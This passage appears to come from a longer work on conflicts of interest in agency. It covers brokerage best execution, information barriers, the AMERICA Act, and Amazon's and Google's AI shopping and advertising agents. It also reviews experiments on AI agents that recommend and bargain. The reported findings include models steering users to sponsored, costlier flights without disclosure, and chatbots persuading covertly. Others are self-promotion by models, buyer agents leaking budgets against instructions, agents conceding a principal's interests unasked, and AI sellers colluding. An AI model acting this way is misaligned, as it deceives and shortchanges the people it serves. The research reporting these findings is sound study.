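Kadiyali and colleagues compare real-estate agents with brokers in financial markets. Some brokers may buy and sell only for their clients. Others may also trade with clients from the firm's own account. Brokers of this second kind usually charge lower fees but give clients worse prices.

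US stockbrokers of both kinds owe their clients best execution. Under Rule 5310 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, a broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a client's order, so that the price is as favorable as possible under current market conditions. The rule doesn't guarantee the best price on every trade. A broker must also consider speed and the chance of completing the order, and must regularly compare its results with those available elsewhere.

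This duty is easier to check for stocks than for houses, because one share of a company is the same as another and US exchanges publish their best prices continuously. Suppose a client wants to buy 1,000 shares when the highest public offer to buy is $20.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $20.04. The broker could send the order to an exchange, where the client would pay $20.04 a share.

Most brokers instead send small investors' orders to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills them from its own account. Wholesalers like these orders because small investors rarely know anything that the wholesaler doesn't. They can therefore afford to give up part of the four-cent gap. Say that the wholesaler gives up one cent a share, or $10 in all. Some of the $10 can go to the client as a better price, and the rest to the broker as payment for order flow, a fee for sending the order. These figures, including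 the $5 commission, are invented:

| Where the order goes | Price per share | Commission | Client pays in all | Broker receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | $20.040 | $5 | $20,045 | $5 |
| Wholesaler, client gets 80% of the $10 | $20.032 | $5 | $20,037 | $7 |
| Wholesaler, client gets 20% of the $10 | $20.038 | none | $20,038 | $8 |
| Another client who is selling | $20.020 | $5 from each client | $20,025 | $10 |

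In the third row, the client pays no commission and gets a better price than the public one, but spends $1 more than the client in the second row. A client who didn't know how the broker and the wholesaler divided the $10 would have no reason to complain.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a similar case against the brokerage app Robinhood in December 2020. Wholesalers had told Robinhood that they usually gave clients about four times as much, through better prices, as they paid the broker. According to the SEC, Robinhood instead agreed to take about four times as much as its clients received. The SEC calculated that these clients lost $34.1 million in total, even after counting the commissions they saved, and that most orders of more than 100 shares would have done better at a competitor. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

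These payments may not be the main reason clients get bad prices. For *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2022), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 market orders through six brokerage accounts at the same time. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% of the trade's value to 0.46%, depending on the account, a difference of $78 on a $20,000 purchase. Payments to the brokers did not explain the difference. Wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for identical orders, and a broker's bargaining power or diligence may matter more than whether it takes a payment.

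The evidence of harm is stronger for limit orders, in which a client names a price and waits. Some exchanges pay brokers a rebate for these orders. In *Can Brokers Have It All?* (2016), Battalio, Corwin and Jennings found that orders sent to the exchanges with the highest rebates were less likely to be filled, and tended to be filled at worse moments. Britain's regulator moved against payment for order flow in 2012. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported that the share of small trades completed there at the best quoted price rose from 65% in 2010 to more than 90% in 2014, though other market changes may have contributed.

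US brokers may take the payments if they publish regular reports on where they send orders and what they receive, and they still owe best execution. In 2022 the SEC proposed a stricter best-execution rule and a requirement to expose many orders from small investors to auctions, which it thought could save investors about $1.5 billion a year. It withdrew both proposals in June 2025. The European Union has banned the payments, and an exemption for countries that already allowed them ended on June 30, 2026.

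Dual agency, in the last row of the table, gives both clients their best result. The buyer pays two cents less than the public price and the seller receives two cents more, so each gains $20. Splitting the difference requires no haggling because the public prices show what each could have got without the other, a reference point that a bicycle sale lacks.

Much as in Illinois real estate, the law restricts a firm more when it advises both sides on whether to make a trade than when it only carries out the trade for them. A US investment adviser may arrange a trade between a client and another customer if the client has consented in writing after full disclosure, and the client can withdraw that consent at any time. This permission does not apply if the adviser recommended the trade to both the buyer and the seller.

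### Keeping one client's secrets from another

A large securities firm may advise a company on a secret merger while its brokers sell that company's shares to the public. Such a firm uses an information barrier, a set of rules and systems that stop one part of the firm from seeing or using what another part knows about its client. The firm typically separates the staff and their files, limits who can open the files, and watches for suspicious trading in the shares of companies it advises.

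A 1968 SEC case against Merrill Lynch did much to establish the practice. Merrill Lynch was helping Douglas Aircraft sell securities when it learned that Douglas's earnings would be far lower than expected. Its staff passed the news to some large clients, who sold their shares before the public found out. Merrill Lynch settled the case and agreed to adopt stronger internal controls. Since 1988, US law has required every broker to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information.

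A barrier protects one client by making the firm less useful to another. A broker on the public side might recommend a stock that colleagues across the barrier know is about to fall. An individual agent who knew this would owe the client a warning. The law instead keeps the broker ignorant. This is fairer to everyone else in the market, but the client gets less than the whole firm could have given them.

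Whether barriers hold seems to depend on the kind of secret. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little evidence that investment banks' connected clients traded ahead of takeovers and earnings announcements. Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, studied a less conspicuous secret, a troubled fund's need to sell a large number of shares quickly. The best clients of the broker handling the sale tended to sell the same shares too and buy them back later at a lower price, which raised the fund's cost of selling by about 40%. Those clients traded as though they had learned of the order, although trading records can't show who told them.

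A merger attracts regulators' attention and gives them an obvious date to check. A client's wish to sell is a routine fact that dozens of employees may see, and a hint about it to a favored customer leaves little trace. The price limits in a bicycle sale, or in a negotiation between two companies, are more like a client's wish to sell than a merger.

### The AMERICA Act

The AMERICA Act, a US Senate bill, would apply some of these duties to advertising. Senator Mike Lee introduced it in March 2023 with ten co-sponsors from both parties, according to his office's *The AMERICA Act* (2023). He reintroduced it on March 13, 2025, and PPC Land lists Amy Klobuchar, Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt among its supporters.

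The AMERICA Act treats buying tools and ad servers as brokerages. The bill would limit the largest digital advertising companies' ownership of multiple kinds of exchanges and brokerages, and would give brokerages duties toward their customers, according to The Lobby News' *AMERICA Act* (2025). The ownership limits apply above a size threshold of $20 billion, which Google's advertising business far exceeds, so Google would have to separate businesses that Judge Brinkema allowed it to keep.

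In the 2023 version, companies with more than $5 billion in digital advertising revenue would also have had to act in their customers' best interests and seek the most favorable terms for their orders. A company below the $20 billion threshold could still have served both advertisers and publishers, but only with an information barrier between the two businesses. These duties would have addressed whether a buying tool served the advertiser's interests, which the antitrust case left open. If a company's tool bought ad space through the company's own exchange when another exchange offered the same space for less, the company would have needed a good reason.

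Best execution would be harder to enforce in advertising than in stocks, because an advertising space has no public price and no identical space to compare it with. An advertiser could check its average results over many purchases, but only with records of the bids and offers that its buying tool did not accept. The 2023 bill also included transparency requirements so that customers could obtain these records.

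The Senate referred the current bill, S. 1060, to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *AMERICA Act* (2025) showed no later action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first.

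## Shopping and advertising agents from companies with a stake in the deal

The AMERICA Act deals only with advertising, but a similar conflict has arisen in ordinary shopping. Amazon runs a shop and sells advertising in it, and now offers AI agents to both the shoppers and the businesses that sell there.

### Amazon's agents for shoppers and sellers

Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a feature of its shopping app, in April 2025. A shopper who searches for a brand may see products that Amazon doesn't stock, under the heading "Shop brand sites directly". If the shopper taps the Buy for Me button and confirms the address and payment method, an AI agent completes the purchase on the brand's website. Amazon gives the brand the shopper's name, address and payment details in encrypted form, and says it can't see the shopper's other orders on the brand's site.

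Amazon describes its Buy for Me agent as acting "on behalf of" the customer, much as the Restatement describes a legal agent. At launch, Amazon took no fee and no share of the sale, according to a Verge report cited in The Keyword's *Amazon tests ‘Buy for Me’ feature, letting shoppers buy third-party products in-app*. Amazon therefore had no reason to want the brand's price to be high, but it had a reason to prefer sales in its own shop. Buy for Me covered only products that Amazon's store did not carry. If a backpack cost $50 on Amazon and $42 from its maker, a faithful buyer's agent would have looked for the lower price, but Buy for Me would not have offered it.

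In May 2026, Amazon made Buy for Me part of a broader agent, Alexa for Shopping, which is free to US customers. The agent compares products, restocks household goods and buys an item when it falls to a price the customer has set. It uses what customers tell their Alexa speakers at home to suggest products, and Alexa uses information from their shopping in turn. Some features clearly help buyers. For example, the agent can show up to a year of price history, so a shopper can tell whether a "sale" price is really low.

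Genasci Smith and colleagues object that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its advice puts the user, Amazon's profit or Amazon's advertisers first. They infer a risk of steering users from Amazon's incentives but present no evidence that it happens. In November 2026, Amazon began letting invited customers order by text message. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that Amazon did not say whether the replies would contain ads.

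Independent businesses make more than 60% of Amazon's online retail sales, according to GeekWire. Amazon gives them an agent called Seller Assistant, which it upgraded in September 2025 to act with the seller's permission as well as answer questions. A year later, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced that the agent would remember each seller's business and could adjust prices around the clock, within limits the seller sets. It also keeps a record of its actions for the seller to check. On its page *Seller Assistant*, Amazon reports that the agent has more than 230,000 monthly users and that sellers accept over 90% of the actions it recommends. That could mean the advice is good, or that busy sellers approve it without looking closely.

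Amazon charges nothing extra for Seller Assistant, but it earns money from much of what the agent recommends. The agent suggests advertising strategies to businesses that buy their ads from Amazon. It also advises them how to divide their stock between two Amazon warehouse services, whereas an independent adviser would compare outside warehouses too. But it warns sellers about slow-moving goods before Amazon's long-term storage fees apply, which saves them money Amazon would otherwise collect.

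| | Buy for Me | Alexa for Shopping | Seller Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it acts for, in Amazon's announcements | the customer | the customer | the seller |
| How Amazon earns money | no fee or share of the sale at launch | sales, sellers' fees and advertising | sellers' fees, storage and advertising |
| Data shared with the other side | name, address and payment details go to the brand | use of target prices by sellers' tools not disclosed | Amazon's "shopping signals" help design sellers' ads |
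| What the user is told about conflicts | outside products appear under their own heading | weighing of Amazon's interests not disclosed | weighing of Amazon's interests not disclosed |

The shoppers' and sellers' agents both run on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. This doesn't mean that they share information, but a shopper's target price would be valuable to a seller. Suppose a seller plans to cut the price of a sunscreen from $12 to $9, and many shoppers have told Alexa to buy it at $10. If the seller knew this, it would stop at $10 and take an extra dollar from each of them. If Amazon charged a 15% sales fee, it would collect 15 cents of each extra dollar.

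Even a strict information barrier might not keep the target secret. A pricing agent could lower the price by 25 cents a day, notice a burst of orders at $10, and infer the shoppers' limit without seeing their instructions. A human seller could do the same, but an agent that works all night on hundreds of products can do it far more often.

### Google's agents and the discount problem

Google's shopping agent works in a similar way. Google announced it in May 2025 and released it in the US that November. The shopper sets a price for a product, and when the product drops to that price, Google asks the shopper to confirm and then buys it from the retailer's website. In January 2026, Google introduced Business Agent for retailers, which answers shoppers' questions in Google Search as the brand's representative. Google supplies an agent to each side, but the retailer remains the seller. Google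 earns most of its money from advertising.

A pilot called Direct Offers, announced at the same time, sets shoppers' interests against retailers'. Retailers tell Google which discounts they are willing to offer, and Google's AI decides when to show one to a person asking for shopping advice. Say that a rug costs $100 and its retailer will accept $80 from someone who would otherwise leave. The retailer wants Google to show the discount only to people who won't pay full price, while every shopper wants to see it. Google can use the shopper's conversation to guess whether they would pay full price. If it withholds the discount from someone who would, that shopper pays the retailer $20 more, and labeling the discount as an ad would not help because the shopper never sees it.

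Google also launched the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. The protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages that lets agents from different companies find products and pay for them. In principle, a shopper could use it to have an independent agent buy from a retailer that uses Google's agent.

### AI agents in advertising

In advertising, companies are adding AI agents on top of the automated buying tools that already place bids. Google's Ads Advisor, added to Google Ads in late 2025, can suggest and make changes to a campaign. *Amazon Becomes Seller, Planner and Grader* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more ambitious agent, Amazon Ads Agent, announced on September 29, 2026. The advertiser supplies a budget, a list of products and approved ads. Amazon's AI then plans the campaign and moves the money between sponsored listings,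 display ads, video and streaming television. Amazon also reports the results, so the advertiser relies on one company to choose the ad space, sell much of it and judge whether the ads worked.

To offer an alternative, independent agents need a common language. In October 2025, a group including Yahoo, PubMatic and the advertising company Scope3 launched the Ad Context Protocol to provide one. An advertiser's agent might ask to reach runners in Chicago, and a publisher's agent would reply with packages of ad space and their prices. The industry's standards body, IAB Tech Lab, has been developing its own framework for agents.

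These deals differ from the auctions in the Google case because the buyer can reveal its spending limit in the request. An agent that asks what it can get for $10,000 has told the seller how much it has to spend. The protocol can carry the request accurately without making either agent loyal. Genasci Smith and colleagues also find no duty of loyalty to the user in the general-purpose protocols agents rely on, and no limit on the commercial use of what an agent learns. These protocols include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data.

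Some of the companies building these systems also serve both sides. PubMatic, one of the exchanges suing Google, has offered advertisers a buying tool called Activate since 2023. PubMatic is much smaller than Google, so its customers can leave more easily, but an advertiser using Activate still has reason to ask whose interests PubMatic puts first.

### The dispute over Amazon's buying tool

Amazon's buying tool for display and video ads can bid for space on outside websites and on Amazon's own properties, such as Prime Video. Some advertisers suspect that it favors Amazon's properties. In Digiday's *An anatomy of the trust fault line running through Amazon's ad ambitions*, an anonymous buyer says the tool's algorithms have tended to do so. Jeff Green, who runs the rival buying tool The Trade Desk and would gain if advertisers believed him, argues that Amazon has an incentive to keep the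 money in its own system, where its margins are higher.

Amazon's ad space may simply be a good purchase. Liz DeAngelis of the agency Brainlabs told Digiday that it can cost less because it avoids several intermediaries' fees. Amazon also has better data on sales in its own shop, where it can follow a customer from the ad to the purchase. A tool that learns from results will tend to favor the places with the most recorded results, whether or not anyone at Amazon intended it. Vlad Chubakov of the agency Delve Deeper added that favoritism is "very difficult for an ad buyer to prove". For example, a campaign may run heavily on Prime Video because many people watch it.

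Amazon replies that advertisers can exclude its properties entirely. It also offers deals that fix placement and price in advance and a reporting service that compares results on and off Amazon. According to Digiday, Amazon believes that good results for advertisers and a good experience for customers reinforce each other.

The option to exclude Amazon is useful, but it is a poor test of favoritism. Suppose Amazon's space and outside space are equally good, and the sales from each rise with the square root of the money spent there, so that spending four times as much doubles the sales. With a budget of $100,000, the results might be:

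| Spent on Amazon's space | Spent elsewhere | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 1,414 |
| $70,000 | $30,000 | 1,384 |
| $0 | $100,000 | 1,000 |

A faithful tool would choose the first row. If Amazon's tool chooses the second, an advertiser that tries excluding Amazon will lose 384 sales and conclude that the tool was right to buy there, without noticing the 30 sales lost to favoritism. The advertiser could look for those 30 by setting separate budgets for the two kinds of space, but a total of about 1,400 sales typically varies by around 37 from chance alone, enough to hide the loss. A large advertiser could repeat the test until the difference became clear, but a small one probably could not and would have to trust Amazon or pool its data with others.

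### Experiments with sponsors

Researchers can test the language models behind such agents more directly by giving a model a sponsor whose interests conflict with the user's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The company's instructions suggested favoring certain airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

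Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it to apparently wealthy users 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. When users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, many models brought up the sponsored one anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but the models that mentioned the sponsored option did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time, on average.

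The size of the commission seems to have mattered less than the suggestion itself. In another version, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and told the model how much money the user had. Most models responded to the cost to the user, but they responded less consistently to the company's earnings. This looks more like compliance with the company's instructions than an attempt to maximize its profit, though the result is the same for the user.

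When the company's instructions told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it in more than 90% of trials. The short user instruction that Maier and colleagues tested in *Just Ask for a Table* worked better. It asks for a neutral comparison table, which the user can check instead of relying on the model's judgment. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models.

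Maier and colleagues also showed how easily an audit can go wrong. In one early run, they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of only 4.7%, because the model grading the answers often reached its output limit before giving a verdict. Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time in their study, compared with about 71% in the original, and they think OpenAI had probably changed the model in between.

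These experiments measured the models' advice, not whether people followed it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
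|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Replacing search with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. When it did, labels and a warning reduced its influence by too little to distinguish from chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, so a provider would lose some sales by avoiding detection.

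It is less clear that these readers were worse off. The sponsored books were no worse on average, and persuaded readers were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer of them kept it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that none of the earlier studies equates a model's choice of product with the benefit a person gets from it. Harm is easier to judge in the travel experiment because the sponsored flight cost about twice as much for a comparable trip.

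*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes auditing an individual AI product by showing a simulated traveler the same holiday twice, once with a message from an agent that knows about commissions and once with a plain list of facts. Across 143 pairs, the agent's message produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 with one model playing the traveler and 3.5 more with another. Liu chose travelers who were close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary customers would probably be smaller. The comparison is also imperfect because a lively message might win more acceptances than a plain list even if its writer knew nothing about commissions.

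A model may favor its own provider without being told to. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified, a small but consistent advantage. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models in word-association tests paired positive words with their own company and its chief executive. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, its preference shifted to that identity. Giving a rented model a shop's brand name might therefore make it favor that shop more, though neither study tested this.

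Using an independent agent would remove some of these pressures, but the shop would still control what the agent sees. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper chose the first product listed in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. When prices were equal, every model tested nearly always chose the first. But when one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet almost never chose it, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so 35% of the time.

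## Experiments in which AI agents bargain for both sides

The AI shopper in those trials could only accept or reject a listed price. Once the seller has an agent too, the price depends on how the two agents behave, and a bad price has several possible causes. One agent may bargain better. The model behind both agents may tend to do something that helps one side, such as conceding early when it sells, even when the agents are equally able. The provider may also have set up the agents to favor someone.

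Swapping the agents' roles separates bargaining ability from a habit of favoring buyers or sellers. Suppose models X and Y haggle over the bicycle, where $100 would split the gain equally. If X gets $110 when it sells to Y and pays $90 when it buys from Y, X is the better bargainer. If the price is $110 whichever model sells, they are evenly matched and something else favors sellers. Favoritism by the provider is harder to isolate, because the provider can train it into a model as a habit. The clearest evidence would come from changing only what the provider earns. If the price rose from $100 to $110 once the provider began to take a share of it, the increase would be hard to explain without favoritism.

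### Anthropic's office markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in a Slack channel, and no human could step in or approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. People exchanged the goods in person afterward.

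Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Because the models were assigned at random and people's belongings and instructions stayed the same, a consistent difference in results should come from the model.

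Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One person sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Because Opus's advantages as buyer and seller were nearly equal, upgrading both sides would have raised the price by only about 23 cents. So Opus was more capable than Haiku, but no more inclined to help sellers. Anthropic notes that some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better trading partners, but that is also an ability.

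The experiment could not have detected a bias that Opus and Haiku shared, because every agent in the market was Claude. If both models raised all prices by $3, comparing them would not reveal it. Anthropic also had no reason to bias the deals, since it took no cut and participants received their $100 plus what they earned from sales, minus what they spent.

Participants seem not to have noticed whether they had Opus or Haiku, the weaker model. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic showed them the results of every run, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. With so few people, about 20 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the experiment could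 have missed a modest preference. Participants were also judging whole bundles of goods, not only prices. Even so, the results suggest that if a provider gave its biggest customers the better model, the others might not complain.

Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Buyers who did so paid no less than other buyers. Sellers who did so got roughly $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

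Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. An agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short chat.

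It also concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they served, and less because of how they traded. An agent can bargain well and keep its principal's secrets but still buy the wrong thing. In the earlier market, for example, one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to a Financial Times story relayed in 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one.

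Most people would probably approve of this generosity in an office book swap. But an agent that is generous without being asked puts someone else's interests ahead of its principal's, and in a house sale that could cost the principal thousands of dollars. This generosity was the closest that either market came to showing copies of one model going easy on each other. All the agents were Claude, so it is unknown whether they would have been as generous to another company's model. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching a fair result.

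### Cars, electronics and houses

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from three companies, whereas Anthropic compared two from one company. Five were OpenAI models, from the old GPT-3.5 to the reasoning model o3. The others were DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and two small Qwen models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, bargaining over 50 products sampled from a list of 100 real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

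Zhu and colleagues tested a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, against a weaker one. As an illustration, the last column applies their average discounts to a car with a retail price of $30,000.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Price of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $28,170 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $29,100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $28,480 |
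| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $24,800 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | $26,620 |

A weak agent cost the seller far more than it cost the buyer, perhaps more because of the retail price than the models. Two strong agents settled only 6% below the retail price, so a weak buyer could lose little more than that 6%, while a weak seller could be bargained down all the way to cost. Otherwise, the results seem to reflect the models' ability. DeepSeek-R1 beat the weaker models in both roles, and in a separate test of six Qwen models, the larger ones bought for less and sold for more.

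Several agents made mistakes that had nothing to do with the other side's skill. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time and sold below cost 7.9% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%, and even o3 exceeded its budget 2.7% of the time. Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Often, the seller asked what the buyer could spend, the buyer answered despite instructions to keep the figure private unless necessary, and the seller then quoted a price close to it. Other buyers kept haggling after hearing a final price until the test ended at 30 rounds.

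A large budget hurt buyers even when their agents didn't reveal it. The agents tended to accept any price below the limit, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets that produced the most and least bargaining. Someone who tells the bicycle agent it may spend $200 could therefore pay more than someone who sets a limit of $120, even if neither agent reveals anything or tries to favor the seller.

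All of these models are now old, and stronger ones make far fewer outright mistakes. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the least capable group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, while the most capable group never did when bargaining with copies of themselves. But the strongest models still differed in how they divided the gain.

### A tilt toward buyers or sellers

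In Liang and Xu's game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. If demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which gives the two sides an expected gain of about $2,160 to divide. When a model bargained with its own copy, the buyer's share of the gain averaged 40% for OpenAI's models and 70% for Qwen's. On the 80-unit order, those shares would mean prices of about $46.20 and $38.10 a unit.

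Liang and Xu measured how often the agents agreed, how many rounds they took, how much of the possible gain they produced, and how they divided it. They tested a strong, a medium and a weak model from each company. Capability mattered most for producing the gain, with the strong models capturing 98.9% of it and the weak ones 91.0%. The division depended more on the provider. OpenAI's three models gave buyers between 38% and 42% of the gain despite their different abilities, and Google's gave them between 44% and 54%.

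Qwen fits this account less well, because its three models ranged from 53% to 91%. The strongest, Qwen3-Max, accounts for much of the 30-point gap with OpenAI. Leaving out each company's strongest model reduces the gap to about 19 points. So the provider helps predict who gets the better deal, but a buyer or seller would still need to know which of the provider's models was representing them.

Two copies of a model are equally capable, so a difference in general ability cannot explain why one does so much better. The prompts told buyers and sellers different things, which may affect every model's split. But all three companies' models received the same prompts, and the order of the companies stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers and when delay carried no penalty. This points to a tendency in how each model makes and accepts offers. Liang and Xu could not say where this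 tendency comes from. It could come from training data or from the way a company rewards its model's answers. A company could also produce the same pattern by deliberately training its model to favor buyers, and this experiment would not reveal that it had done so.

Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' strongest models with one another. The table shows the buyer's share of the gain, with the same-model results on the diagonal. Qwen's 59.1% when buying from GPT-5.2 is calculated from the other figures they report.

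| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

The 91.4% reflects Qwen3-Max's softness as a seller more than its skill as a buyer. When it bought from other companies' models, it got about 60%, less than Gemini-3-Pro got as a buyer, and every buyer did best when Qwen was the seller. Gemini was the strongest bargainer overall, but it split nearly evenly with itself because its copy bargained just as hard.

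A seller could lose a lot by sharing a provider with the buyer. If both used Qwen3-Max in the $2,160 example, the seller would receive about $190, compared with about $880 if it used GPT-5.2 against the same buyer. The difference arises because Qwen3-Max is worse at selling, so the seller would lose money even if its agent bargained as well as it could and nobody leaked a secret or took a commission.

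Liang and Xu also paired two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 35.2% of the gain when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, and 52.3% when the models swapped roles. Here ability does explain the difference, as it did with Opus and Haiku. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, partly because it held out longer. A provider that quietly gave the larger model to one of its two clients could shift a similar share of the gain to that client.

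A provider that writes the hidden instructions for both agents could shift the split even more, in every deal, by changing two numbers in those instructions. In the game, each agent's prompt stated how much value each side lost with every round of delay. In the OpenAI pairings, changing those figures moved the buyer's share between about 26% and 67%. The figures had this effect even though Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had none, because "negotiate hard" gives an agent no reason to refuse any particular offer, while both agents can work out from the stated losses which of them should give way.

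### Whether copies go easy on each other

Two copies of one model might settle sooner than two different models would, or concede more readily, because each finds the other's arguments natural. *MERIT* gives some support to this idea, since most models closed more deals with models from their own series. Liang and Xu's results mostly do not support it. The strongest models they tested reached agreement every time, whether they faced a copy or another company's model, so sharing a model could not have produced extra deals.

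Using the same model on both sides also made little difference to how the gain was divided. The buyer's share averages 61.1% across the table's diagonal, which holds the same-model deals, and 60.5% across the other six cells. The comparison is fair because each model buys and sells equally often in both groups.

One can also predict how a model would do against itself from its results against other models, assuming that a buyer's strength and a seller's weakness simply add up. The predicted buyer's shares are roughly 41% for GPT-5.2, 56% for Gemini and 84% for Qwen, compared with actual shares of 38%, 54% and 91%. The first two differences are small enough to be chance. Qwen's is larger, so its copies may interact in some way that favors the buyer, but one model is not enough to establish a general rule.

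However, if both copies eased off equally, the split would stay the same. Quicker agreements would be a clearer sign of mutual softness, but the evidence on speed is thinner. Same-model pairs took 2.98 rounds on average, while fully rational bargainers would have needed 1.25, so they were hardly rushing to agree. Another clue is how much of the possible gain each pair captured. Mixed pairs of the two OpenAI models captured 96.8% and same-model pairs 96.1%, which is no real difference. Qwen3-Max is again the exception, capturing 98.7% with its copy but only 91.9% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini.

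There is clearer evidence that AI agents in general avoid lopsided deals. When the seller could afford to wait and the buyer could not, the buyer should in theory have received about 13% of the gain. Buyers got 40% when copies of the same model bargained, so the patient seller's agent gave up more than a quarter of the gain. Mixed pairs of the strongest models similarly gave the buyer 46%. This leniency therefore does not come from sharing a model, and a client could not avoid it by hiring an agent from another company, at least among these three. A seller who could have waited gets less from an even split than a tougher agent would have won, even though the split looks fair to an outsider.

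Project Deal is a weaker test because all its agents came from one provider. The all-Opus run that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three runs, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199. These totals at least give no sign that the more uniform market produced extra easy deals.

Research on collusion mostly concerns sellers who cooperate against buyers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which AI sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another. If one provider's model served most of the bicycle shops in a city, a buyer could overpay everywhere even with a perfectly loyal agent.

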